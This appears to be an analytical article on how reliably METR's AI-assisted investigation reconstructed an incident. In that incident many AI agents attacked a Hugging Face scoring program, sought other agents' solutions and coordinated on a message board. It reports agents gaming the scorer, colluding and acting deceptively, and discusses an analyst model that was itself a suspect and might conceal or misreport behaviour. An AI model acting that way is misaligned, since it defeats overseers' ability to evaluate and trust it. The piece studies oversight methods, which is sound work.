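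METR did little checking of its finding about the agents' motives. Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. They labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the first motive to be the main one for about 60 agents and the second for about 30. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, but it had no time to inspect the labels in detail and says that the two motives were often hard to separate.

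Other evidence also supports the conclusion. Days before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, so they had little need to steal them. They continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. This evidence makes the general claim about motive more credible than the exact percentages.

People outside the investigation can check much less. The private version of the report had over a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a second account, but METR's findings informed OpenAI's analysis, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

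### Checks with an answer that could be looked up

The most useful check tested whether the investigators had the right transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an agent search for the transcript in which each message was written. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent traced only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then tried about 300 other messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, which showed that the investigators had been working with a minority of the relevant activity.

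OpenAI then supplied a much larger dataset, and the investigators traced another 100 messages. This time the agent found the exact command that had written the message in 93 cases, and METR believes that agents in the dataset were responsible for six more. (Its detailed breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so one of the counts must be off by one.) METR concludes that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. That slightly overstates the result, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of just under 95%, but the new dataset is clearly an improvement on the earlier one.

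In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, METR's Ajeya Cotra says the larger dataset let the investigators reconstruct the agents' main projects. Before they had it, they could see agents talking about holds and vetoes but could not tell how much was real coordination and how much was play-acting. Patel remarks that without this one check, they might have missed the scale of the incident.

Tracing worked because the messages and the transcripts came from different records. If an agent wrote a message, its transcript should contain the command that wrote it. An analyst might miss that command, as happened with some of the first fifteen, but it could not easily invent a match, because anyone with access could compare the command with the message. The errors therefore mostly made the dataset look less complete than it was.

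The investigators also had to work out when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Command outputs sometimes included the real time. A program collected these times and estimated the rest by assuming the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

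That test was easier than the real task. Known times tend to occur close together, so most of the hidden ones had near neighbours, while times in the longest gaps had none. The worst error in the test was about nine hours. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had read ten of these times from command outputs, which were accurate to within a few seconds, and estimated the other ten, which were accurate to within a few minutes. But if one in ten of all estimated times were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include none of the bad ones about 35% of the time. METR accepts that some times could be off by hours, which matters most when it tries to work out which agent discovered something first.

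A count is easier to check when each item has a definite answer, as two figures in METR's table of messages illustrate. The table lists 429 messages that agents signed cryptographically to prove who wrote them. A program can test whether a signature matches its author's public key, so this count should be close to exact. The table also lists 351 messages from traps meant to report on the scoring program. The text of these messages doesn't show whether the scoring program triggered the trap or the agent did so by accident, and METR expects most of the 351 to be false positives.

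These successful checks mainly tested the completeness and timing of the data. They do little to validate the analysts' claims about what an agent intended or whether an account was fair, because no record contains the answers.

### When the analyst is one of the suspects

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query. METR says it can't rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled, particularly since reading about agents helping one another might have made it more inclined to do the same. Cotra told Patel that the method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that tried to hide the most worrying behaviour.

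In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the flagged attempts as failures, 71 hours if it removed them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

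METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR formed a similar impression of the agents' judgement in the July investigation. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written better-calibrated reports. That is plausible, but no human researcher analysed the same transcripts for comparison. The analysts' overall error rate also can't be worked out from the errors METR found.

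In defence of the method, METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. METR noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, though it is not confident it would have. Greenblatt adds that the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage. They also improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts.

Three people could have read very little of the material, which is a convincing reason to use a model but not to trust all its findings equally. Findings that something is absent depend most on the analyst's honesty. A dishonest model would have found it hard to fake who wrote a message, but it could have reported no serious attempts to deceive humans by leaving out any it found.

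More time and people would have helped, as would having a second model, from another developer, analyse the transcripts. That model would have had no part in the attack, though models from different companies often make similar errors. The investigators could at least have started by reading the passages on which the two models disagreed. METR does not say whether it could have used a second model.

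### What would show whether human checking keeps up

Greenblatt believes that better AI is making incidents easier to investigate, but not fast enough to keep up with how much harder they are becoming to understand. This case may also have been easier than later ones will be, because the agents reasoned and communicated in natural language and were not generally much more capable than people. Future incidents could involve far more activity. His view is informed by his work on this investigation, but one investigation can't establish a trend.

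Researchers could measure the trend by planting errors. They would start with transcripts whose important events they already know, and prepare an analysis that contains some false claims and omits some real events. Investigators would have a fixed number of hours to find the errors, using any AI tools they like. The researchers would repeat this with 10, 100 and 1,000 transcripts. If the share of errors that investigators catch fell from 80% to 60%, planting about 80 errors at each size would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the fall. They would need to score false claims and omissions separately, since METR's experience suggests that people are much slower to notice omissions.

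To test whether analysts adopt an agent's viewpoint, researchers could use transcripts in which agents give false descriptions of harmful actions. One group of analysts would see the full transcripts, and another would see the actions without the agent's written reasoning. If the first group gave more lenient accounts of the same conduct, the reasoning would be influencing them. Repeating the test with analysts from several developers would show whether they are especially lenient towards models from the same developer.

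Researchers could test for dishonesty by secretly instructing some analysts to conceal one kind of behaviour, then asking investigators to identify which analysts are unreliable. They should include honest analysts as controls, so that investigators cannot succeed by distrusting every analyst.

People can check the analysts' accounts against their own reading of the transcripts, but this is slow and only possible on a small scale. At 46 hours per transcript, reading ten of the Hugging Face transcripts would take one person about twelve working weeks. The readers should choose the transcripts at random and write their own accounts before seeing the analysts' accounts. Ten transcripts are too few to estimate the rate of rare errors, but they could show whether the analysts regularly leave out events that a careful person would think important.
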